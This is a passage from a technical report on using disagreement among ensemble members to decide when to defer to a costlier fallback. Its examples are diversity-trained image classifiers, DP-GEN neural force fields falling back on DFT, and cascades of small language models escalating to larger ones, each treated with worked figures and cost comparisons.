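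Before any deferral, the ensemble ranked images best overall, with an AUROC of 0.852 for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. At the standard threshold, however, it detected only 49.4% of glaucoma cases, against 70.5% for SWAG. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, the ensemble detected 4.2% of cases and its AUROC fell to 0.532. All seven methods did so badly on these photographs that Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on them. It is therefore unknown how many of the missed cases the ten networks agreed on.

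### Training members to differ

Random starts leave the differences between members to chance. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, instead train members to differ, with a method called D-BAT that uses a set of unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. The first network trains normally. The second has to fit the same labelled data and disagree with the first on the unlabelled images. For a yes-or-no question, its loss is

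$$\text{training loss}+\alpha\cdot\bigl[-\log\bigl(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities of "yes" on an unlabelled image, averaged over all such images, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that two answers drawn from the two networks would differ. If both networks say 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 with natural logarithms. If one says 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20.

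In the earlier tank parable, suppose the unlabelled set contains Soviet and American tanks in both sunshine and cloud. If the first network classifies by brightness, the second is penalised for doing the same, but it can fit the training labels by using the tank itself. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If colour and shape predict the label equally well and the first network uses only colour, the second will use only shape, provided the unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data.

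One test of D-BAT used images of digits in which each digit had its own colour during training and a random colour during testing. An ordinary network learnt the colours and got 12.3% of test images right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT networks got 90.2%. In a harder version, where the networks learnt the digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled images showed only the digits 5 to 9, accuracy still rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. On tissue images for cancer detection, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one.

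Disagreement between the two networks would expose the colour shortcut, but it would also cause too many deferrals. With ten digits in random colours, the network that uses colour would agree with the one that uses shape only about one time in ten. A rule that defers on any disagreement would therefore defer roughly 90% of the images, even though one network is right on 90% of them. A small labelled sample from the new setting could show which network to trust, and the system could then drop the other.

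D-BAT also depends on the choice of unlabelled images. If they all share an obvious mark, such as a tint from a different camera, the second network can match the first on ordinary images and give the opposite answer whenever the tint is present. It then satisfies the objective without learning anything new about the tanks.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set. Its method trains members to disagree on hard training images, where the ensemble's loss is high. To save computation, it compares one random pair of members at a time and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. The disagreement score takes the highest probability any member gives each class and sums these over all classes, so it is roughly the number of different answers the members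 give.

The resulting five-member ensemble predicted an average of 1.4 different classes per image on familiar photographs and 4.1 on an unfamiliar set called OpenImages. The score's AUROC on OpenImages was 0.941, compared with 0.909 for the confidence of one network. The same score gave only 0.589 for five members trained without the disagreement term, although these members shared most of their layers and so were more alike than those of a full deep ensemble. The gain in detection came with a drop in accuracy on familiar images from 85.4% to 82.9%. In the version that best detected corrupted photographs of familiar classes, the five members each predicted a different class for nearly every image, and the ensemble classified only 1.0% of ordinary images correctly. That version could flag inputs for another classifier to defer, but it could not classify the remaining inputs itself.

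*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested more widely how accuracy changes when training rewards disagreement on the labelled data. The reward improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it reduced accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, a strong reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Large networks are already right and confident about most images, so the members can only differ more if some of them become less confident or wrong. The paper also found that ensembles that predict numbers, such as those for atomic forces, can avoid this problem because overestimates and underestimates cancel.

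These accuracy figures are for averaged predictions with no deferral. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the extra disagreement fell on errors, but the images on which Abe and colleagues induced the most disagreement were largely ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly, so a deferral rule would use many of its deferrals on them. Their objectives used only labelled training data, whereas D-BAT applies its penalty to other images, where it need not conflict with a known correct answer.

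Training for disagreement can expose a shared shortcut if another feature also fits the training labels and the two features predict different labels for some of the unlabelled images. Like query by committee, it can't correct errors in the labels, because every member is still trained to fit them. A rare fault can also remain if no unlabelled image triggers it, since the penalty then doesn't push the members to differ there.

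## Neural force fields that fall back on quantum calculations

In the thyroid study, uncertain images went to a radiologist, whose time is scarce. In simulations of atoms, the fast model is a neural network that approximates a quantum-mechanical calculation. The fallback is the original calculation, which is slow but can be run by a computer on any input.

These simulations, known as molecular dynamics, move atoms in very short time steps and need the force on every atom at each step. The standard way to get accurate forces is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate treatment of the quantum mechanics of electrons. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Potentials for Materials Science* that the computation DFT requires normally grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms multiplies the computation per step by about eight. In *DP-GEN*, Zhang, Wang and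 colleagues (2019) put the usual limit for DFT simulations at hundreds of atoms and about a ten-billionth of a second of simulated time. The computation for a neural force field grows only in proportion to the number of atoms, and researchers have used one to simulate more than 100 million atoms.

The network takes the positions of an atom's neighbours within a fixed cutoff distance and outputs an energy for that atom. These energies add up to the total energy, and the force on an atom is the rate at which that total falls as the atom moves. Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match DFT results for a set of configurations (arrangements of atoms).

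Deferring to DFT cannot correct DFT's own errors. For example, DFT gives 1.02 electronvolts (eV) for the energy needed to create a vacancy, or missing atom, in copper. The measured value is 1.29 eV, and the networks of Zhang and colleagues give 0.99 eV. Tests of neural force fields usually count a difference from DFT as an error, regardless of the experimental value.

### How DP-GEN chooses configurations

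DP-GEN, the open-source program that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses disagreement to decide which DFT calculations are worth running, as in query by committee. It starts from a small set of DFT results and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains four networks that share the same data and differ only in their random starting weights.
2. It runs many short simulations with one of the networks, at a range of temperatures and pressures, and records the configurations that occur.
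3. It computes the forces that all four networks predict for each configuration, and from these a disagreement score.
4. It sends some of the configurations with intermediate scores to DFT and adds the results to the training data for the next round.

The score is the largest standard deviation of the predicted force over all atoms. If network $m$ predicts the force $F_{m,i}$ on atom $i$, and $\bar F_i$ is the average of the four predictions, then

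$$\epsilon=\max_i\sqrt{\frac14\sum_{m=1}^{4}\lVert F_{m,i}-\bar F_i\rVert^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use forces because the energy is a single number for the whole configuration, so a failure at one atom can easily go unnoticed. For copper, they sort configurations using two bounds, in eV per ångström (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre).

| Score (eV/Å) | Category | What DP-GEN does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Accurate | Accepts the networks' forces |
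| 0.05 to 0.20 | Candidate | May send the configuration to DFT |
| 0.20 or more | Failed | Discards the configuration |

DP-GEN discards the configurations with the highest scores, which an ordinary deferral rule would send to the fallback first. It does this because the configurations come from the network's own simulations. In early rounds, a poor network can push atoms almost on top of each other, which would not happen in the real material. A better network would not produce such a configuration in an ordinary simulation, so labeling it would be of little use. Wen and colleagues add that DFT calculations often fail to converge for unphysical configurations. If a discarded configuration was realistic, it can occur again in a later round, when the networks may disagree about it less.

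The user has to choose the bounds for each material. Wen and colleagues list 0.03 and 0.13 eV/Å for magnesium, but 0.20 and 0.35 eV/Å for tungsten. They advise setting the lower bound above the smallest error the network can reach, because otherwise too many configurations stay above that bound however long the process runs.

Some methods use two thresholds without an ensemble. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes a score that measures how far an atom's surroundings lie outside the range of the training data. A score above 1 means the model is extrapolating, and a score above about 10 means its prediction is too unreliable to use even temporarily. In one test, raising the threshold for a DFT calculation from 1 to 11 reduced the number of calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error stayed near 0.015 eV/Å, but the largest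 error rose.

### Four predictions of a force

Suppose the four networks predict the following forces, in eV/Å, along one direction and agree exactly about the other two directions.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Atom B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Atom C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

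If a configuration contains one atom like B and 31 like A, its score is 0.11, which makes it a candidate. If the score were the average over the atoms, it would be only 0.025, and the configuration would pass as accurate. A configuration with an atom like C scores at least 0.38, and DP-GEN discards it.

Now suppose that every atom in a configuration is like A, but that DFT would give a force of 1.60 eV/Å on one of them. All four networks are wrong by about 0.6 eV/Å on that atom, although their predictions differ by at most 0.06. The score is still 0.02, so DP-GEN accepts the forces and does not run the DFT calculation that would reveal the error.

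### Results for copper

Zhang and colleagues ran 48 rounds for copper. The simulations produced 25 million configurations, of which they labelled 7,646, or 0.03%, with DFT. The share of candidates may have been higher, because the program capped the labels in each round at 300 per crystal structure for bulk copper and 100 for surfaces, choosing at random among the candidates.

The resulting model was accurate for many properties, including the energies of three crystal structures that were not in the initial data or among the starting points of the simulations. It calculated the energy of a fault in the stacking of atomic layers as 36 millijoules per square metre, compared with 38 from DFT and 73 from a leading conventional model.

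However, the spread among the four networks predicted the remaining errors poorly. Zhang and colleagues report this spread next to each prediction, so readers can compare it with the prediction's difference from DFT.

| Property of copper | DFT | Networks | Spread (standard deviation) | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a vacancy (eV) | 1.020 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Energy of an extra atom, first position (eV) | 3.616 | 3.472 | 0.006 | 24 |
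| Energy of an extra atom, second position (eV) | 3.999 | 4.149 | 0.007 | 21 |
| Stiffness against shear (gigapascals) | 81.6 | 75.7 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Energy of a stacking fault (mJ/m²) | 38.1 | 36 | 2 | 1 |

The errors are at most about 7%, which many users could accept, but for three of the five properties the error is at least 20 times the spread. These are properties of whole crystals rather than the individual forces that DP-GEN scores, so they do not test its bounds directly, but they show that four networks can agree very closely on a value that is several per cent off.

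### Configurations that no simulation visits

DP-GEN can score only the configurations that its simulations produce. Wen and colleagues describe a titanium model built with DP-GEN that gave too low an energy for slip along one crystal plane and too high an energy for slip along another. These errors made it unsuitable for studying how titanium deforms. The researchers had to add deformed crystals to the training data by hand and give them 100 times the usual weight. Wen and colleagues suggest stopping the labelling once more than 99% of configurations score below the lower bound, but that percentage includes only configurations that the simulations produced.

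The network can also keep its simulations from reaching a configuration that matters. In a study of 112 materials by Chepkasov and colleagues, force fields had very low test errors but gave qualitatively wrong behaviour in rare events for about 9% of the materials. In copper iodide, atoms spontaneously form a certain defect, but the model had not learnt that this state was stable. An ordinary simulation with such a model is unlikely to reach the defect, so the ensemble's disagreement about it is unlikely to be measured.

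One remedy is to add an artificial force that pushes the simulation towards configurations where the networks disagree. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test on acetylacetone, a small molecule in which a proton can jump between two oxygen atoms. At 350 kelvin, an ordinary simulation produced no jumps in half a billionth of a second, while the simulation with the added force produced 90. This works if disagreement rises on the way to the missing configurations.

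### Compressed and stretched carbon

Using disagreement as a signal relies on the assumption that it grows as configurations become less like the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They used 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite), keeping a tenth for testing.

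One study built ensembles of 100 members in four ways: resampling the training data, changing the random starting weights, switching off random units of one network, and saving one network at different points in its training. On test configurations similar to the training data, the average spread was close to the average error for most methods. The spread for individual configurations generally correlated only weakly with their errors, except in the ensemble with resampled data, whose spread was often too narrow.

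The researchers then compressed and stretched perfect crystals and compared the predicted energies with DFT. As a crystal left the range of the training data, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three forms of carbon, although graphene and graphite showed it only when the researchers changed the spacing of the atoms by up to 20% rather than 10%. SchNet, a different type of network, also gave too narrow a spread, which levelled off in some cases.

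Diamond was the worst case. Its true energy rises when the crystal is stretched, but the predicted energy stayed nearly flat. Most of the DFT values lay more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's mean. The training data included 759 diamond configurations, but the atomic surroundings in them overlapped little with those in the crystals tested.

A disagreement score that levels off can still support deferral if it stays above the threshold, but one that falls is more dangerous. If disagreement peaks at moderate compression, a threshold just below the peak defers the moderately compressed crystal but accepts the prediction for the strongly compressed one, where the error is larger. With DP-GEN's two bounds, a configuration's label could similarly change from "candidate" back to "accurate" as the configuration became less realistic.

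The energy test does not show how the force score would behave in the same crystals. Kurniawan and colleagues also calculated vibration frequencies, which depend on forces. For diamond, the spread in these frequencies was wide, but the true values still lay outside it.

### Why the members extrapolate alike

Kurniawan and colleagues looked for a cause in the networks' activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its inputs. The function they used levels off at fixed values for large inputs. Far from the training data, many units might reach those values, so the outputs would stop changing and the spread would stop growing. In strongly compressed graphene, the units of the last layer had reached these values. But they had also done so near the normal spacing, where the networks had plenty of training data, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

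If the effect did occur throughout a network, it would be worse for forces than for energies. A force is the slope of the energy, and the slope of a constant is zero. Several networks could then disagree on the energy of two atoms pressed together yet all predict no force between them.

Disagreement can also underestimate error when an unfamiliar molecule is made of familiar parts. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, trained ensembles on nine small organic molecules and tested them on a tenth. When the tenth was uracil, disagreement underestimated the error most for the carbon atoms in its ring. The training data contained many carbon rings, so the ensemble members probably all treated these atoms like the carbon atoms in those rings. But uracil was the only one of the ten molecules with nitrogen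 in its ring, and the members had never learnt how that changes the forces on the carbon.

Disagreement did better when the training data covered all ten molecules. It correlated strongly with force errors, but its correlation with energy errors was only 0.37, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Beck and colleagues got the same energy figure from eight complete networks and from a design that needs less compute, with eight output layers on one shared network, each trained on a separate part of the data. When the parts overlapped, the correlation fell to 0.29. The results for forces support DP-GEN's choice of score. Beck and colleagues also tested a drug-like molecule, with training data from 300 kelvin and test data from 1,200, and found no atoms with a large force error and low disagreement. The higher temperature distorted the molecule, but the ensemble had been trained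 on it, whereas the uracil test used a molecule absent from the training data.

Members also share the limits of their design, so giving them different starting weights cannot reveal an effect that none of them can represent. For example, if two configurations differ only beyond the cutoff distance from an atom, each member must give that atom the same energy in both. Wen and colleagues consider this reasonable for metals, but not for materials in which electric forces act over long distances.

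### Alternatives to disagreement

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested a four-member ensemble on 3.76 million molecules absent from its training data. The rank correlation between disagreement and energy error was only 0.229. They then used disagreement to mark half of the molecules as unreliable, and counted a prediction as reliable if its error was below 1.64 kilocalories per mole. The marks were right for 57.6% of molecules. Calling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60%, the share with errors below the limit, but a somewhat fairer baseline is marking a random half as unreliable, which would have been right for 50%. Disagreement therefore carried only a little information.

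PROBE, an alternative to ensemble disagreement, trains a small classifier to recognise unreliable predictions from the internal values of a single network. It classified 71.6% of the molecules correctly and adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run that network, whereas a four-member ensemble needs four times as much computation as one member. The predictions it called reliable had an average error of 1.19 kilocalories per mole, against 4.21 for the others. Unlike disagreement, PROBE must first be trained on a large set of examples with known errors.

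Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested whether such an add-on still works on unfamiliar problems. One of their methods measures disagreement among several small output networks attached to a large, fixed network. On familiar materials, the rank correlation between disagreement and error reached 0.64. They also applied the method, without further training, to seven sets of molecules attached to surfaces. In the basic version, the correlation was negative for four of the seven sets, so a threshold would have tended to defer the better predictions. With a more broadly trained force field and more training data for the add-on, only one set had a negative correlation. Further training on examples from the hardest sets made the correlations positive.

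Chepkasov and colleagues reviewed more than 70 studies and conclude that committee disagreement often tracks errors weakly and that no method is best everywhere. In some tests on chemical reactions, choosing configurations to label by how strongly the training examples constrain a single network worked better than choosing them by disagreement. But they still consider an ensemble a practical option if someone has checked it on the system being studied. They cite a six-member ensemble for crystal defects whose disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.88 with energy errors and 0.70 with force errors. Beck and colleagues found the opposite, with disagreement tracking force errors better than energy errors, so a check on one system may not carry over to another.

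Such a check is easier here than in medicine, because DFT can label any configuration that the ensemble kept. If 300 kept configurations, chosen at random, contain no large errors, the true rate of large errors is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 DFT calculations, roughly four times as many as Zhang and colleagues used to build the whole copper model.

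## Small language models that escalate when their answers differ

In simulations of atoms, DFT is both the fallback and the standard for a correct answer. A small language model usually defers to a larger one, which is right more often but can also be wrong. The larger model may cost only five or fifty times as much to run as a small one, so the cost of running several small models on every question matters a good deal.

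### Tiers of models and a vote

Agreement-Based Cascading, a method from Kolawole and colleagues, needs no training. It arranges existing models in tiers, from the cheapest to the most expensive. Every model in the first tier answers the question, and if enough of them agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it passes the question to the next tier. The last tier may be a single model, and its answer is final.

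If a paid service returns only text, the agreement score is the vote share. If the developer can see the models' probabilities, the score is the average probability the members give to the majority answer. For example, three members might choose the same label with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The vote is unanimous, but the average is 0.6, so a rule with a threshold of 0.7 would defer the question.

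With a safe deferral rule, undetected errors make up at most a small share $\epsilon$ of all inputs. A two-tier cascade's other errors all come from the large model, on deferred inputs. The cascade's error rate therefore exceeds that of the large model by at most $\epsilon$. The exact difference is

$$P(\text{kept})\times\bigl[P(\text{ensemble wrong}\mid\text{kept})-P(\text{large model wrong}\mid\text{kept})\bigr].$$

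This can be negative. If the ensemble keeps 80% of inputs and is wrong on 2% of those, where the large model would be wrong on 3%, the cascade's error rate is 0.8 percentage points lower than the large model's. The bound $\epsilon$ applies to all inputs, so if $\epsilon$ is 1% and the ensemble keeps half of them, up to 2% of the kept answers may be wrong.

Kolawole and colleagues typically use about 100 labelled examples to choose a threshold at which the share of examples answered wrongly and not escalated is at most $\epsilon$. When three models vote, the only real choice is whether to require two matching answers or three. On ImageNet, thresholds from 100 examples were close to those from larger samples.

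A sample this small cannot rule out rare failures. A failure that affects one question in 1,000 would be missing from it nine times out of ten.

### What the ensemble costs

If one member costs $c_0$, Kolawole and colleagues model the cost of $k$ members as

$$c_0\,k^{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the degree of parallelism, from 0 if the members run one after another to 1 if running them all costs no more than running one. Let $\gamma$ be the cost of one member as a share of the large model's cost, and $d$ the deferral rate. The average cost, as a share of always using the large model, is then $\gamma k^{1-\rho}+d$.

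The 26% in the report's opening example is for three members run in sequence, each costing a fiftieth as much as the large model. If each costs a fifth as much, the total rises to $3/5+0.2$, or 80% of the large model's cost.

| Cost of each of three members | Total in sequence, 20% deferred | Total in parallel, 20% deferred | Deferral rate that cancels the saving in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 of the large model | 26% | 22% | 94% |
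| 1/25 | 32% | 24% | 88% |
| 1/5 | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The parallel figures apply to waiting time, or to hardware that would otherwise be idle. A provider that charges by the token (a word or piece of a word) bills for all three answers whether or not they run in parallel. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a cascade runs the cheap model on every question, so it is not automatically cheaper than calling the expensive model directly.

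Kolawole and colleagues report savings in three settings. In the first, small models run on a phone or similar device and the large model runs in a data centre, so the main saving is in communication. In simulations, the cascade reduced communication by a factor of 14 for judging whether film reviews were positive, 8 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. For the film reviews, the device handled 93% of inputs and sent only the other 7%, about a fourteenth, to the data centre.

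The second setting uses rented processors, with cheaper ones for the lower tiers. The paper reports at least a threefold saving for images and 10 to 30% for language tasks, but its detailed figures show a smaller saving for ImageNet. Those figures also match a calculation that counts only the cost of the tier where each input exits. Deferred inputs use the earlier tiers too, and including those costs at the same prices reduces the savings considerably.

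| Task | Kept by first tier | Reported cost ($ per hour) | Cost including earlier tiers | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 0.79 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| ImageNet | 52% | 0.74 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Choosing how a sentence continues | 71% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | 93% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Financial news on Twitter | 65% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On the financial news, the saving falls from 24% to about 2%. The cascades were still usually one or two percentage points more accurate than the best single models.

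The third setting is paid access to language models. The first tier had two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. The second had three models with 27 to 72 billion, and the last was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a conversation, legal texts and news headlines. The cascade was as accurate as three other kinds of cascade and cost 2 to 25 times less. Two of those three need a trained component to decide when to defer, and one of these two also has the small model check its own answer eight times. The savings are relative to the other cascades, not to always using the largest model.

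At September 2024 prices, one million tokens cost $0.58 from the three first-tier models together, $2.58 from the second tier and $5.00 from the largest model. If all answers are equally long, a question that passes through all three tiers costs roughly $8.16 per million tokens, 63% more than sending it directly to the largest model. The second tier saves money only if it settles more than 52% of the questions that reach it.

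### Answers in free text

A vote works for labels and numbers, but two correct translations of a sentence rarely match word for word. A rule that required identical text would defer nearly all of them. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, therefore compare the answers by similarity. For each answer, they compute its average similarity to the other members' answers:

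$$o_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\text{sim}(y_i,y_j).$$

The highest of these averages is the agreement score. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns the answer with that score. Otherwise, it defers the question to the large model.

Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.3, and B and C 0.4. The average similarity to the other two answers is 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C. The score is the highest of these, 0.65, and the system returns B if it does not escalate the question. One poor answer lowers this score less than it would lower the average over all pairs, which here is 0.53.

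Soiffer and colleagues tried several measures of similarity. Some count shared words and phrases. Others use a small neural network that either has been trained to imitate human ratings or turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. These measures can miss small but important differences. For example, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" share most of their words, and a network may also rate them as similar.

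The ensemble members came from five model families and had between about 500 million and 8 billion parameters. The fallback was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers compared their method with token confidence, which uses the probabilities a small model gave to the tokens of its own answer. The table gives the quality each method reached with 40% of the large model's computation, on a scale that differs by task.

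| Task | Agreement in meaning | Token confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The method also saved time when the members ran in parallel. It reached 98% of the large model's quality on SQuAD in 163 milliseconds per question, compared with 221 for token confidence and 410 for the large model. Weak members were still useful. Two of the three in the SQuAD ensemble had only about a billion parameters.

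For summaries and translation, the differences in quality are very small. Several of the small translation models already exceeded 98% of the large model's score, so deferral could add little. The figures are for the ensemble that did best on each task, and an ensemble chosen in advance might do less well. On TriviaQA, agreement was clearly worse than token confidence. Its answers are short and the small models are often wrong, so comparing the meanings of their answers provides less information.

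Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied a more compute-intensive ensemble of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters and from a different developer. They chose models of similar size so that each deserved about the same weight, and models from different developers because slightly altered copies of one model would agree too easily.

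The score separates a model's disagreement with itself from its disagreement with others. Suppose a model answers the same question several times, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but 0.40 to the ensemble's answers. Its own inconsistency is $1-0.95=0.05$, and the gap between the two similarities is $0.95-0.40=0.55$. The total uncertainty is the sum of these, 0.60. If the model's answers instead had a similarity of 0.40 both to each other and to the ensemble's answers, the total would still be 0.60, but the gap would be zero.

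The gap was most useful when the model was consistent. Among the most consistent 5% of answers, wrong answers had a significantly larger gap than correct ones. Across ten tasks, the total ranked errors better than inconsistency alone, even though Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers per question for both scores, with two from each of five models for the total and ten from one model for inconsistency. The gap helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. But at a deferral rate of 20%, the ensemble would save money only if an answer from the large model cost more than 12.5 times as much as one from a small model, because each question needs ten small-model answers.

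### A second model reads the first one's answer

Writing an answer takes a language model one step per token, whereas it can process an existing answer in a single pass. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this to measure disagreement more cheaply. One model writes an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$. A second model then processes the question and answer together, which gives the probability $p_v$ that it would have assigned to each token. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

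$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. It is 1 if the second model was certain of every token, and it rises as the tokens become more surprising to that model. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10.

The same pass gives another score, cross-model entropy, which measures the second model's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

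Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the second model's perplexity detected the first model's errors with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Perplexity did better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. For one pair of similar size, OLMo and Qwen, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90, while entropy had 0.50, which is no better than chance.

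They also measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that deferral recovers, averaged over all deferral rates. Deferring at random would recover half. On MMLU, deferring based on the first model's entropy recovered 55%, and deferring based on perplexity recovered 80%.

The first model's own uncertainty did better on some other tasks. On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, its mean AUROC was 0.78, against 0.75 for perplexity. With a passage, cross-model entropy scored 0.74, slightly above the first model's entropy at 0.73, and perplexity did worse. The most extreme case was Qwen checking Mistral's answers, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. The two models have almost the same accuracy on this task. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Perplexity can also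 penalise a correct answer because of its wording.

A more accurate second model helped on TriviaQA but made no clear difference on MMLU, where models of similar size from different families gave some of the best results. This suggests that different training can matter more than greater ability on multiple-choice questions.

They also compared both scores with ordinary disagreement, in which the second model writes its own answer and the system checks whether it matches the first model's. The table gives the mean AUROC for pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points.

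| Signal from the second model | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Whether its own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Comparing answers was best on all four tasks, and by far the best in mathematics. A worked solution with one slip still consists mostly of unsurprising tokens, so the average hides the slip, but the final number is different. But writing a second answer takes up to $T$ times as much work as reading the first. If the second model is also the fallback, as in the deferral tests, making it answer every question would remove most of the saving. Reading every answer also takes work, and longer answers take more.

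### Routers that choose before any answer exists

A router chooses a model based only on the question, so it can send a hard question straight to the large model without running a small model first. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared routers with cascades on five datasets, using eight models from five providers. Its cascades deferred when a single model's token confidence was low, rather than when an ensemble disagreed.

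For each model, the router used a small classifier to estimate, from the question's text, the probability that the model would answer correctly. It picked the model with the best balance between this probability and its usual cost. Averaged over a range of budgets, the router did better than the best cascade on four of the five datasets, although the two were almost equal on MATH. The table shows how much each saved at 90% of the top accuracy, compared with always using the most accurate model.

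| Dataset | Best two-model cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.1% | 64.9% |

The router's advantage came mainly from skipping the small model's answer. When Bouchard used the router's predictions inside a cascade, they did worse than token confidence on four of the five datasets. TriviaQA was the only dataset where the router did not succeed, because the text of a trivia question gave almost no information about whether a model knew the answer.

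This objection applies more strongly to an ensemble, because each input requires paying for answers from several small models. On MMLU, the cheapest model cost 16% as much as the most accurate one. Three models at that price would cost 47% as much, so they could save at most 53%, even if they never deferred, compared with the 74% saved by using one model's confidence. On MATH, three of the cheapest models would cost only 13% as much as the most accurate one, which leaves much more room for savings. Bouchard also found that cascades through a full chain of models did worse than the best pair on every dataset, which is consistent with the earlier estimate that a middle tier often costs more than it saves.

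Cascades are sometimes more accurate than routers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, paired an 8-billion-parameter model with a 26-billion-parameter one. They adjusted each model's confidence to match how often it was right, and combined the two models' outputs on deferred questions if this had helped on a labelled sample. On MMLU, the cascade was 80.6% accurate at 79% of the large model's cost. RouteLLM, a trained router, was 78.4% accurate at 61% of the cost, and the large model alone was 79.1% accurate. Using three small models would be a poor choice here, because together they would cost 92% as much as the large one.

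A system can also combine routing and cascading. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) uses estimates of quality made before and after a model answers. It reports improvements over either approach alone of up to 8% on one collection of tasks and 14% on another.

A signal that detects errors well may still reflect little more than how difficult the question is. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested disagreement among ten answers from one small model. On artificial arithmetic problems, the signal looked strong, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did just as well without using a model. On questions about obscure facts, deferring to the large model helped little because it lacked the knowledge too. For an ensemble, it also matters whether disagreement adds information beyond what the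 question itself provides, and whether the fallback can answer the deferred questions.

An ensemble of small models can catch some failures that a router may miss. A router learns from labelled questions, so it does not learn to avoid a small model on a rare type of question missing from those examples. Several small models can still disagree on such a question, even if it looks easy, provided they do not share the failure.

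## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Ensemble members might share fewer failures if different people build them without consulting each other. Software engineers tried this long before language models existed. In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification, and all the programs run on the same inputs. The system usually takes a majority vote, but some early systems had only two programs and switched to a safe fallback when the two disagreed.

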